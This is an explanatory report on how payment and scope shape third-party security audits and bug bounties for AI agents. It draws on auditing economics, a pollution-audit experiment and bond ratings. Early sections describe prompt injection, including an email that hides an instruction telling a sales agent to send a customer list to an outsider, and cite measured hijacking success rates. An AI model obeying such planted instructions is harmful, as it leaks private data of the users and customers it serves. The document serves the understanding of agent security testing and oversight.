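# Incentives in the market for third-party security audits of AI agents

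## Who tests AI agents from outside, and how they are paid

A third-party security audit of an AI agent is a search for security flaws by people who do not work for the company that makes the agent. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as browsing, running code or sending email, with limited human supervision. The auditors may belong to a hired firm, work alone for rewards, or assess the product against a written standard. The company under review usually chooses and pays its own auditor. This auditee-pays arrangement raises an old worry about auditor independence, which means that the auditor has nothing to gain by overlooking or softening a finding.

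How companies choose and pay these reviewers, and what they let them publish, plausibly affects which flaws become known. There is little direct evidence about agents so far, and much of what researchers know comes from older markets, especially audits of smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move assets automatically.

### Why agents are hard to test

Suppose a company called Marlow sells an AI sales agent to other businesses. The agent reads incoming email in a sales inbox, looks up the sender in the customer database, writes a quote and sends it. Marlow rents the underlying model from an AI developer, writes the instructions and surrounding software itself, and connects the agent to another company's calendar tool. Each customer picks the settings, including whether the agent may send email without a person's approval.

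Suppose a stranger emails a sales agent and hides a line in the message telling it to send the customer list to an outside address. If the agent does so, the attack is a prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page, email or file that an agent reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses nearly the same example. It attributes the danger to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. A sales agent needs all three to do its job.

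Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers mostly solved this by passing the visitor's text to the database in a form that it can never run as a command. A language model can't keep instructions and data apart in this way, because it processes both as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. For that reason, David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that prompt injection may never be fully cured, and advises designers to limit what a hijacked system can do. An auditor can assume before starting that some injection will probably work on most agents, so the useful finding is what an attacker can reach with it.

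Repeating a test may also give a different result, because identical prompts can lead to different actions, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave an agent ordinary office tasks in a simulated workplace and planted malicious instructions in the material it had to read. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% with a single attempt and 80% when staff tried each attack 25 times. The model dates from October 2024, so these rates are out of date, but the number of attempts still matters. If an attack has a 5% chance of working on each independent try, an auditor who tries it once will miss it 19 times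 out of 20, while one who tries it 25 times will see it succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. This also makes it harder to pay researchers by result, since Marlow's engineers may well fail to reproduce a real flaw if the attack works only one time in twenty.

The effort put into designing attacks matters at least as much as repeating them. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for the model they were testing, the strongest one succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest stock attack. A cheap audit that ran only the stock attacks would have made the model look safer than it was.

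It can also be unclear who is responsible for a flaw. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility among the model's developer, the company that deploys the agent, the makers of its tools, the outside services it deals with and its users. Marlow can authorize an auditor to attack its own software but not the calendar company's servers, and the model's developer may update the model the week after the audit ends. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said it was unclear whom to tell about a flaw in a model that many other companies build on.

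The settings used in a test can also cause disputes. For the paper *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks attacking six instances of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. They had disabled the guardrails and given the agents broad access. In OpenClaw's account of its security work, its founder complains that they wrote up the results as if ordinary users ran the software that way. Whether a failure under such settings counts against the product depends on the scope of the audit or bounty, which lists the components and types of flaw it covers.

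### Four ways to buy a test

Marlow begins with a fixed-fee audit, a security review by a hired firm whose fee does not depend on what it finds. It collects quotes and picks a firm. They discuss the scope, but Marlow makes the final decision because it holds both the money and the code. The agreed scope covers Marlow's own software and the agent's handling of email, but not the calendar tool. Two testers work for three weeks and deliver a report that ranks each flaw by severity. Marlow pays when it receives the report. A real contract from May 2023 had similar terms. UKEF, the British government's export credit agency, bought a year of penetration testing (authorised attacks on its own systems) for £70,000, payable in arrears once the supplier had produced the final report. Under Marlow's contract, Marlow owns the report and the firm may not publish without consent.

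A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay any outsider who reports a qualifying flaw. Testers decide for themselves whether to take part, but Marlow still sets the scope, the reward for each level of severity and the proof it requires. It pays only when it accepts a report as valid, new and within scope, so a researcher earns nothing for a month of work that finds no flaw, or for reporting a flaw a day after somebody else. Researchers have some leverage because they know about the flaw before Marlow does. But to get the reward, they must let Marlow use the report and stay silent until it has fixed the flaw or agreed to publication.

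An audit contest is a time-limited competition in which many reviewers share a prize pool according to the flaws they find. Marlow puts up $50,000 for a two-week contest through a platform, which publishes Marlow's proposed scope, admits the entrants and judges their reports. Say the platform gives eight points for a severe flaw and one for a moderate flaw. If one entrant finds a severe flaw and two others each find a different moderate flaw, they receive $40,000, $5,000 and $5,000. Sherlock, which sells both contests and ordinary audits, writes in *Smart Contract Audit Cost in 2027* that how much of the pool the client pays out also depends on how serious the findings are. The entrants give their findings to the platform and Marlow. Contest platforms for smart contracts often publish the judged findings afterwards, but a company with a closed product would probably try to negotiate to remove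 that term.

Finally, Marlow seeks certification, a statement by an outside body that a product or company met a written standard. The standard's author decides most of what the assessor must check, but Marlow chooses which agents to submit and which approved assessor to hire. Marlow owes the fee whether or not it passes, but an assessor that fails many clients may expect fewer of them to return. Marlow can publish the certificate and keep the detailed report private. Standards for agents also have few settled measurements to use. In January 2026, CAISI (2026) was still asking the public how to measure and improve agent security.

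These purchases don't usually include a back-check, which is a second, independent inspection that tests whether the first auditor reported accurately. Smart contract audit firms do sell a follow-up review of the client's repairs, typically for $5,000 to $20,000 according to Sherlock's *Smart Contract Audit Pricing*, but that review doesn't check the auditor's first report.

### The sellers and their prices

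Marlow would most likely buy its fixed-fee audit from a security consultancy such as Trail of Bits, an American firm that audited OpenClaw in 2026. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own announcement, reports 24 confirmed flaws, of which two were high severity, 16 medium and six low. Several of the recurring problems concerned permissions more than hostile text. Permissions failed to carry over correctly from one step of a request to the next, or the software checked one resource and then acted on another.

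The audit was also an exception to the simple arrangement in which the audited party pays. Trail of Bits did the work under a programme that OpenAI runs with it for open-source software. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, each engagement begins in consultation with the project's maintainers. OpenAI, the sponsor, also had ties to the project. OpenClaw's founder leads a team at OpenAI, which also provides the project with computing. An outside sponsor can have its own stake in the result of an audit, though nothing suggests that these ties softened any finding.

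Published prices for testing AI agents are scarce, but some can be found in suppliers' rate cards on the British government's purchasing marketplace. One supplier's card, *G Cloud 14* (2026), lists AI penetration testing at £1,600 a day, a third more than the £1,200 it lists for conventional penetration testing. NCC Group, a large British consultancy, lists security testing in general at £500 to £2,500 a day.

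Among accounting and certification firms, Schellman assesses agents against the AIUC-1 standard and says it never also acts as a consultant. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) puts the whole process at four to eight weeks for most clients and gives no price. Bounty platforms such as HackerOne run reward offers on a company's behalf and help sort incoming reports, as HackerOne does for OpenAI's open-source programme. The company sets the rewards, as OpenAI does in its bounty for agent flaws.

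Non-profit evaluators tend to depend more on grants and donations than on fees from the companies they examine. One of them, Humane Intelligence, helped convene the workshop at Stanford HAI. Rumman Chowdhury, then chief executive of Humane Intelligence, argued there that companies that write and grade their own tests can get biased results.

Smart contract auditors have also begun to sell agent reviews. Zealynx's *AI Security Audits* offers quotes based on the number of tools, agents and connected servers, and describes the firm's AI work as newer than its other work and "largely behind NDAs" (non-disclosure agreements). Chainscore Labs, a smaller seller, posts starting prices of $8,000 for up to 500 lines of code and $25,000 for up to 2,000. Only its top tier, which has no listed price, includes a public attestation. Pricing by lines of code is normal for smart contracts but suits agents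 badly. Marlow's own code might be short even though its agent can read an entire inbox, so a price based on code length would pay for little of the auditor's time despite the large exposure.

### What smart contracts can teach

Smart contracts matter here because their failures are so visible. They run DeFi protocols, which are financial services such as lending or exchange, and a flaw can let a stranger withdraw the deposits. RareSkills' *Smart Contract Audit* describes an audit as an expert review meant to ensure that users will not lose funds in this way, and notes that audits have no official standard. Zealynx, which charges $6,000 per week of an auditor's time, estimates that a serious audit costs roughly $15,000 to more than $100,000.

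Thefts from smart contracts leave a public trace, and many projects publish their audit reports, so researchers can compare the two. The comparison is subject to selection bias if projects that buy audits differ in risk from those that do not. A project that holds $100 million has more reason to buy an audit and also attracts more thieves, so audited projects could lose money more often even if every audit helped. A smart contract in a given state also always responds to the same input in the same way, but an agent may not. Figures on how many flaws auditors catch will therefore probably apply less well to agents than findings about how auditors respond to pay.

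### Searching, reporting, publishing

For agents, the nearest thing to a public trace is the vendor's security advisory, a public notice that describes a flaw and what users should do. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws, which security tools use to warn users. Advisories and CVEs often link to each other. One OpenClaw entry in the GCVE vulnerability database, supplied by the security data company VulnCheck, classifies the flaw as a failure to limit how often someone can interact with the software, and links to the vendor's advisory and the fix.

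Before a flaw in Marlow's agent can appear in a public record, people have to decide where to search, whether to report and whether to publish. Incentives affect each decision, and outsiders can't easily tell their effects apart. An empty record is equally consistent with a sound product, a product that nobody examined closely, and one whose flaws somebody found and kept quiet about.

When a client pays for an audit, the scope and price determine where testers look. Marlow left the calendar tool out of scope, so its hired testers have no reason to examine it. Other researchers choose products that can build their reputations. OpenClaw's founder calls every CVE against the project a "career trophy", and the security firm AISLE advertises its place at the top of a leaderboard, with credit on 15 of the first 73 published advisories. The smart contract auditor CertiK published its own study of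 the agent, the *OpenClaw Security Report*. Researchers would gain no such recognition from finding flaws in Marlow's obscure, closed product. A single search also doesn't find every flaw. Trail of Bits quotes a maintainer whose project had been audited the year before and had since received countless AI-assisted reports. An engagement under OpenAI's programme still found nine new flaws in the project in four days. Sellers choose their testimonials, so this result should not be taken as average.

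Testers' incentives can affect how they rate a flaw's severity. A hired firm that hopes for next year's contract may gain by rating a severe flaw as moderate. A bounty hunter may be tempted to overstate a flaw's severity because the reward rises with it, and the pursuit of reputation can have the same effect. Between January 10 and April 30, 2026, OpenClaw logged 1,309 reports and closed 746 of them (57%) as invalid. It closed 95 of the 109 labelled critical. The project's maintainers made those judgements, and they also have an interest in the outcome. Some outsiders who test without an invitation may not report flaws at all for fear of legal trouble, and speakers at the Stanford HAI workshop asked for legal protection for them.

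The vendor usually decides whether to publish findings, unless the tester is free to publish without it. OpenClaw had published 535 advisories by the end of April, and because it is an open-source project, its repairs are public anyway. Marlow can repair its agent on its own servers, keep the audit report confidential and display the certificate. A buyer comparing the two would find hundreds of published flaws in OpenClaw and none in Marlow's agent.

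## What economic theory predicts about auditors and bounty hunters

A buyer who finds no published flaws in Marlow's agent would want to know whether its auditor was skilled enough to find a serious flaw and would have reported it. Accounting researchers ask the same about financial audits, because companies also hire and pay the accountants who check their books. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a problem in the client's accounting system and report it. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng) calls this one of the two most cited definitions in the field.

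The chance that an audit reveals a severe flaw is the chance that the firm finds it multiplied by the chance that the firm reports what it finds. A firm that finds 60% of severe flaws and reports 90% of those reveals 54% of the total. A more skilled firm that finds 80% but reports only half of those reveals 40%. Outsiders can rarely observe any of these numbers, and Simunic and Stein (1986) argue in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* that outsiders rely on the audit firm's brand name instead. Skill and honesty are also hard to separate in practice because, as Arruñada (2000) points out in *Audit Quality*, an auditor may not look for problems it would rather not report.

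### When silence pays

An auditor that hopes to work for the same client again has a reason to please it. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, linked this pressure to how audit firms bid. As Simunic and Stein summarise the argument, an auditor learns a client's systems during the first audit, so later audits cost it less. Firms competing for a new client therefore bid below cost in the first year and expect to recover the loss from later fees. If the client leaves early, the auditor never recovers that loss, so the client has some power over what the auditor writes.

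DeAngelo argued that reputation counters an auditor's incentive to hide problems to keep a client. An auditor caught doing so may lose its other clients, so the profits it expects from them act as a "collateral bond". Large firms have more of these profits to lose, so DeAngelo expected them to be more independent.

Suppose the firm that Marlow hired has found a severe flaw. Leaving aside conscience and legal liability, the firm gains by reporting it only if

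hR > rV

Here V is what Marlow's future business is worth to the firm, and r is how much the report raises the chance of losing that business. R is the firm's loss if its reputation is damaged, and h is the chance that the hidden flaw later surfaces and people trace it to the firm.

These numbers are illustrative assumptions. Marlow's future business is worth $200,000, and a damaging report raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points, so reporting costs the firm $60,000 on average. A scandal would cost it $1 million, so silence costs $20,000 on average if h is 2% and $100,000 if h is 10%. The firm does better by hiding the flaw if h is below 6% and by reporting it if h is higher. A small firm with only $150,000 to lose from a scandal would stay silent unless h exceeded 40%.

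The temptation is probably stronger than the condition implies, because a firm that would never omit a flaw might still understate its severity. If the flaw caused trouble later, the firm could point out that it had reported it.

A fixed fee also weakens the incentive to keep looking, even for a firm that would report whatever it found. If h is again 10% and a missed flaw damages the firm's reputation as much as a hidden one, finding and reporting the flaw saves the firm $40,000 on average, which is the $100,000 expected loss from a scandal minus the $60,000 cost of annoying Marlow. If another week of testing has a 20% chance of turning up such a flaw, the week is worth $8,000 to the firm, so the firm will stop testing if the week costs $10,000 in wages.

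Early critics found gaps in DeAngelo's argument. Simunic and Stein note that nobody had shown auditing to have a significant learning curve, and they call the link between a firm's reputation and its chance of discovering problems very vague. Arruñada objects that large audit firms tend to have large clients, so independence may depend more on how widely a firm's income is spread than on the firm's size, since an auditor with one client has no other business to lose.

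There is some evidence that reputation can matter more to auditors than the value of a big client. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that, among companies in possible financial distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a "going concern" report, a warning that the company might not survive. The study attributes this to auditors protecting their reputations. The collapse of a large client presumably draws more attention, so h and R may rise along with V.

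### Why agent failures are harder to trace

Smart contracts and agents differ mainly in h. After a public theft from a smart contract, readers of a published audit report can see which firm reviewed which version of the code and whether the vulnerable part was in scope. Clients can then hold the loss against the auditor, so researchers can try to measure R in that market.

If Marlow's agent emails a customer list to a stranger, outsiders may see no sign of it. Marlow might find the message in its own logs and fix the problem without telling anyone. Even an outsider who learned of the leak would struggle to show that the auditor should have caught the flaw behind it. The audit report is confidential, and the auditor can blame a later update to the model or say, with some justification, that prompt injection works on most agents.

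The chance of tracing a failure to the auditor can by itself determine whether the auditor reports a flaw. Suppose a hidden flaw has a 20% chance of surfacing. If people can trace one in ten of these failures to the auditor, h is 2% and the auditor in the example above stays silent, but if they can trace half, h is 10% and the auditor reports the flaw. Marlow could raise h without publishing any findings by naming its auditor and releasing the dates and scope of the audit, but it has little reason to do so unless its customers ask.

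### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Marlow can also avoid a strict auditor before testing begins, for example by asking three firms for quotes and choosing the one that proposes the narrowest tests. Arruñada argues that a healthy company wants an auditor whom outsiders trust, while a company in trouble would prefer one that depends on the company but looks independent, since a favourable report is worthless if readers discount it. If the deception becomes a scandal, it also devalues the audits of the auditor's honest clients, so they have a reason to leave a firm they suspect.

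Companies that change financial auditors to get a more favorable opinion may not get one. Arruñada cites research by Krishnan, who found that companies were more likely to change auditors after a conservative opinion. The results of a later study by Krishnan and Stephens were consistent with the new auditor seeing the same private information as the old one and reaching the same view. This is less reassuring for audits of AI agents, because a new financial auditor has to examine much the same accounts, while Marlow can give a new security firm a narrower scope.

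It may also matter who chooses the auditor. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, find that members of audit committees, the groups of directors who evaluate a company's auditor, value accurate opinions highly. This suggests that not every client wants leniency. But a company like Marlow may have no such committee, and the manager who hires its security auditor may also have promised customers a launch date.

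### What a bounty hunter can expect to earn

Bounty hunters have no annual fee to protect, so they have less reason to hide a flaw from the vendor. But they must first decide whether to look for one. A hunter who cares only about money searches if the expected payout exceeds the cost of searching. The expected payout is the reward multiplied by the chances of finding the flaw, of being first and of having the report accepted.

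Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, describe bug bounties as a winner-take-all race. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) offers a simple way to work out how rivals affect a searcher's chance of winning. Each searcher finds the flaw with the same probability f, and the prize goes at random to one of those who found it. If n people search, at least one finds the flaw with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. By symmetry, each searcher's chance of winning is that probability divided by n.

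Suppose, again with assumed numbers, that Marlow offers $10,000 for a flaw that each hunter has a 20% chance of finding. Marlow accepts 70% of genuine reports, and each search takes $500 worth of a hunter's time.

| People searching | Chance that somebody finds the flaw | Expected payment to each, before costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $1,400 |
| 5 | 67% | $941 |
| 13 | 95% | $509 |
| 20 | 99% | $346 |

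Hunters should keep joining until there are 13, which gives Marlow a thorough search. A harder flaw, which each hunter has only a 5% chance of finding, would earn a hunter $350 on average, even with no rivals. Nobody looks for it, although the same bounty attracts 13 hunters to the easier flaw. Real hunters differ from one another more than this example assumes. *Crowdsearch* (2023) models each person as having a private cost of searching, interpreted as ability, so an expert might still find the hard flaw worth pursuing.

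Agents behave inconsistently, which reduces what a bounty hunter can expect to earn. If Marlow's engineers often fail to reproduce an attack, the chance of acceptance might fall from 70% to 20%. The easier flaw would then be worth only $400 to a lone hunter, so the hunter would not pursue it.

A flaw outside the scope has no chance of being accepted, so the expected payment is zero whatever the reward and however serious the flaw, and the hunter would lose the $500 spent on the search. If Marlow's bounty excludes the calendar tool, as its fixed-fee audit did, only an attacker has a financial reason to examine it. Some hunters may look anyway for the sake of their reputations, which Gal-Or and colleagues model as a separate benefit, but a hunter gets less recognition for a discovery that the vendor keeps quiet.

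In Gal-Or and colleagues' model, bounty hunters and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. A larger bounty makes hunters work harder and raises the chance that one of them finds a flaw before an attacker does. The vendor also benefits from controlling when the public hears about the flaw, because it has time to prepare a repair. In the meantime, users may face a risk they don't know about.

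*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) extends this model to the rules that platforms and vendors have introduced against floods of poor AI-generated reports. In May 2026, GitHub began to require a working demonstration of each flaw, and the platform Cantina takes a deposit that it keeps if a report is spam. Such rules add a fixed cost of taking part for researchers but not for attackers. In the model's basic set-up, a higher cost cuts the pool of expert hunters from about 26 to about 9. The vendor then suffers more from attacks but spends less on reading reports, so it benefits overall only if reading them was expensive enough. Vendors that would be hurt most by a breach are the least likely to benefit.

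Requiring proof can also exclude honest reports. Oyama and colleagues describe how the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and got no reward because the reviewers wanted proof that would have amounted to an attack. A hunter who has found a way to extract Marlow's customer list has a similar problem, since the most convincing proof is the list itself.

### Auditors that use the same AI model as the product

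An auditor with no financial reason to overlook a flaw may still miss it because its tools share the product's weaknesses. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, what technology it shares with the product (the "substrate"), and whether anyone could have altered the evidence.

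| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared technology | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model and version, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same company | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the company hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records in a log with outside witnesses |
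| 3 | An auditor that a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays | No shared AI component, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records from a protected system that proves which code ran |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because somebody who wants an undeserved good report will attack the weakest point. Marlow's hired firm earns a 2 for control. If the firm tests the agent with a tool built on the same model and relies on Marlow's ordinary logs, it earns a 0 for shared technology and a 1 for evidence, so the whole audit gets a 0. If Marlow refuses to say which model it uses, the grade for shared technology can't exceed 1. A human tester who repeats the important checks by hand shares none of the agent's components.

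The reasoning behind the scale for shared technology is statistical. Suppose that the agent and an AI auditor each miss a given flaw with probability p, and that ρ measures how strongly their misses coincide, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (always together). The chance that both miss the flaw is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If the agent and the auditor each miss a given flaw with probability p = 0.3, and their misses have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss it is 9% at ρ = 0, 19.5% at ρ = 0.5 and 30% at ρ = 1. Marlow wants the auditor to catch the flaws that the agent missed. The auditor catches 70% of those flaws at ρ = 0 and 35% at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 1 it catches none of them, no matter how little it gains from leniency.

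Hiring more auditors of the same kind helps less than one might expect. If n auditors have the same correlation ρ with one another, their effective number is

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, three auditors count as 1.5 independent auditors and ten count as about 1.8, and the total never exceeds two. Using different vendors doesn't remove the problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study by Kohli in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes, which implies a ρ of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring AI-generated text, though, and AI auditors may behave differently.

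The effective number is calculated from how much a panel's average result varies, and it doesn't determine the chance that every member misses the same flaw. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit this objection to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations. With p = 0.1 and ρ of about 0.44, all nine reviewers miss a flaw 4.6% of the time if some flaws defeat every reviewer, but the figure can be as low as 0.9% if flaws only vary in difficulty. An injection that works on a whole family of models would be a flaw that defeats every reviewer, but nobody has measured how common such flaws are in audits.

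Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate the share of an agent's missed flaws that different audits would catch and report. Among the types of flaw it can see, an internal team using an AI tool from the agent's model family would catch and report 5.9%. This is a 9.9% chance of catching the flaw multiplied by a 60% chance of reporting it, much like DeAngelo's definition. The figures follow from parameters they declared, not from measurements. Over the ranges they consider plausible, the 5.9% varies from 2.0% to 15.7%, and they warn against quoting such numbers as expected rates for any real system.

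The same caution applies to their more striking comparison, which doesn't establish whether Marlow should worry more about its auditor's software or about who pays. In the worst case, an internal team with different technology and secure records scores 51.6%, while an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family scores 8.9%. These scores assume that the internal team reports 60% of what it catches and the outside firm 90%, but payment may change how often auditors report what they find. If the internal team reported only 10%, its score would fall to 8.6%, slightly below the outside firm's.

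### Paying auditors for catches or for vigilance

If clients reward leniency, a government or another sponsor might pay auditors itself. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, argue that the obvious scheme, paying them for every problem they catch, could destroy the market for good AI auditing.

The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and it requires every company to have an auditor. Auditors choose between high and low quality. In the main example, a high-quality auditor detects an unsafe company 60% of the time and a low-quality one never does. High quality costs an extra 1 unit. The government can't tell the two kinds of auditor apart, but companies see their auditor's quality before deciding how to behave. Some companies are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are safe only when they face a high-quality auditor. Over time, auditors and companies copy peers who earn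 more, so the model belongs to evolutionary game theory.

Suppose the government pays 1.2 units for each unsafe company caught. Companies that face a good auditor behave well, so the auditor catches nobody and loses the 1 unit that a good audit costs. A low-quality auditor also catches nobody but loses nothing. Auditors learn to stop paying for good audits, and companies become unsafe again.

Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor the 1.2 units and taking the money back from any that fail to detect an unsafe company. When companies adjust their behaviour to the auditor, a good auditor now earns 0.2 and a poor one earns nothing. High-quality auditing spreads, but not to every auditor. If companies become safe regardless of who audits them, a poor auditor keeps the whole 1.2, and audit quality falls again. The scheme also works less well with only about ten AI companies, and it can slow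 useful products when the risks are low.

The argument against paying for catches is weaker for security flaws than for deliberate misconduct. A careful company still makes programming mistakes, so a skilled tester will usually have something to find. Bova et al. treat bug bounties differently because companies offer them voluntarily and don't expect punishment for what hunters find. They think the same problem would arise if a regulator began to penalise companies based on bounty results.

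Their preferred scheme is also demanding, because it requires the government to discover the failures that auditors missed. The model assumes that the government does, which means a very high h in the earlier condition. The model also matches companies with auditors, so Marlow could not shop around. A sponsor that wanted to pay for vigilance in testing agents would first need mandatory incident reports, a second check of a sample of audits, or some other way to learn about failures like Marlow's leaked customer list.

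## Experiments and natural comparisons of who pays the auditor

In 2009 and 2010, researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat stopped a group of factories from choosing and paying their own pollution auditors, and sent other inspectors to check the auditors' work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results. Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Other economists have studied a bond rating agency that changed who paid it, and garages that test car emissions while competing for customers.

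### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire a private firm for an audit every year. Auditors spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent their report to the plant and to the state regulator. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

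Regulators, auditors and plants nevertheless agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. At those prices, many auditors probably skipped measurements. Many of the most reputable auditors told Duflo and colleagues they had cut back or closed their auditing business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

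The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for treatment and left the rest under the old rules. They assigned each treated plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.

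In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of untreated plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups. The particle figures below come from boiler chimneys. The last three rows combine all the air and water pollutants. The two figures for treated plants that give the last gap are calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

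| | Untreated plants | Treated plants |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it), according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| The same, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap between auditors and back-checks | 29 points | 5 points |

Auditors falsely passed about 29 of every 100 readings at untreated plants, and the treatment cut that rate by about 80%. These are shares of readings, not plants, because auditors take several readings at each plant.

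Auditors seem to have picked numbers just below the limit, which would pass without attracting attention. The clustering of their readings there is weak evidence on its own, because plants that clean up just enough to comply would produce the same pattern. But the back-checks found no such cluster, and 59% of their particle readings at untreated plants were over the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors'.

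Some audit firms worked for both groups at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a treated plant than at an untreated one, so the treatment didn't work merely by attracting more honest firms. When the researchers compared the same firms' readings with back-checks, they found an effect in the same direction, but the estimate was less certain. A buyer judging an audit of an AI agent might learn as much from the terms of the auditor's contract as from knowing which firm did the audit.

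Treated plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of untreated plants, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the overall difference comes from a few very dirty untreated plants. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

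Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the worst polluters had the most reason to expect the regulator to act on an accurate report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

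A second experiment in the same project supports this reading. The researchers arranged for retired staff of the regulator to inspect a random half of a larger group of plants more often, which raised the average from 1.4 inspections a year to 3.1. In Duflo and colleagues' preliminary results, those plants received more citations but few extra costly penalties, and their pollution did not fall significantly. Unlike pollution, which mostly harms other people, a leaked customer list would also harm Marlow, so Marlow has some reason to fix what an auditor finds even if no regulator reads the report.

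The extra work of a proper audit cost about $400 per plant per year, and the back-checks added $180. Duflo and colleagues put the total cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at about $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, because they had to guess how much harm each pollutant does.

### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of changing who paid. Treated plants could no longer dismiss their auditors, who earned nearly twice the usual fee and faced back-checks. Random assignment left auditors with almost no future business to lose by reporting a problem, and back-checks made hiding one riskier, so either could have made auditors more honest.

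The parts probably needed one another. An auditor who received a higher fee but faced no back-checks could keep the money and still invent readings. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor who faced back-checks would still gain from a reputation for leniency. And a randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory bills would still have to skip measurements. Duflo and colleagues make all three arguments, but their sample was too small to test each part separately.

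The bonus can't explain the whole effect, because auditors at treated plants reported higher pollution from the start of the first year, when all of them received the same fee. The readings then fell gradually over the year, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the bonus began, the readings rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to those at untreated plants.

Paying auditors for accuracy seems to have helped, but the evidence is weaker than that from the main experiment because every treated plant entered the bonus scheme at the same time, and other things changed around then. The researchers assigned auditors to plants again for the second year, and they had shown auditors how the new formula would have scored their first-year readings. Learning that someone was scoring their readings might have made auditors more careful even without the bonus.

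The bonus in Gujarat rewarded auditors for agreeing with the back-check, so an auditor could earn the full bonus by correctly reporting that a plant was clean. This avoids the problem that Bova et al. found with paying auditors per catch.

### Bond ratings when the issuer pays

In the bond market, the source of payment changed without an accompanying reform of monitoring. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and a rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower, called the issuer, is to repay it. Rating agencies used to charge the investors who read their ratings. Under the later issuer-pays model, the issuer pays for the rating, much as Marlow pays for its own audit.

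Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the delay to compare how the two agencies rated the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. If companies had become safer borrowers, Moody's ratings should have risen as well.

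S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. According to Jiang and colleagues, this lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if the prospect of fees influenced the ratings.

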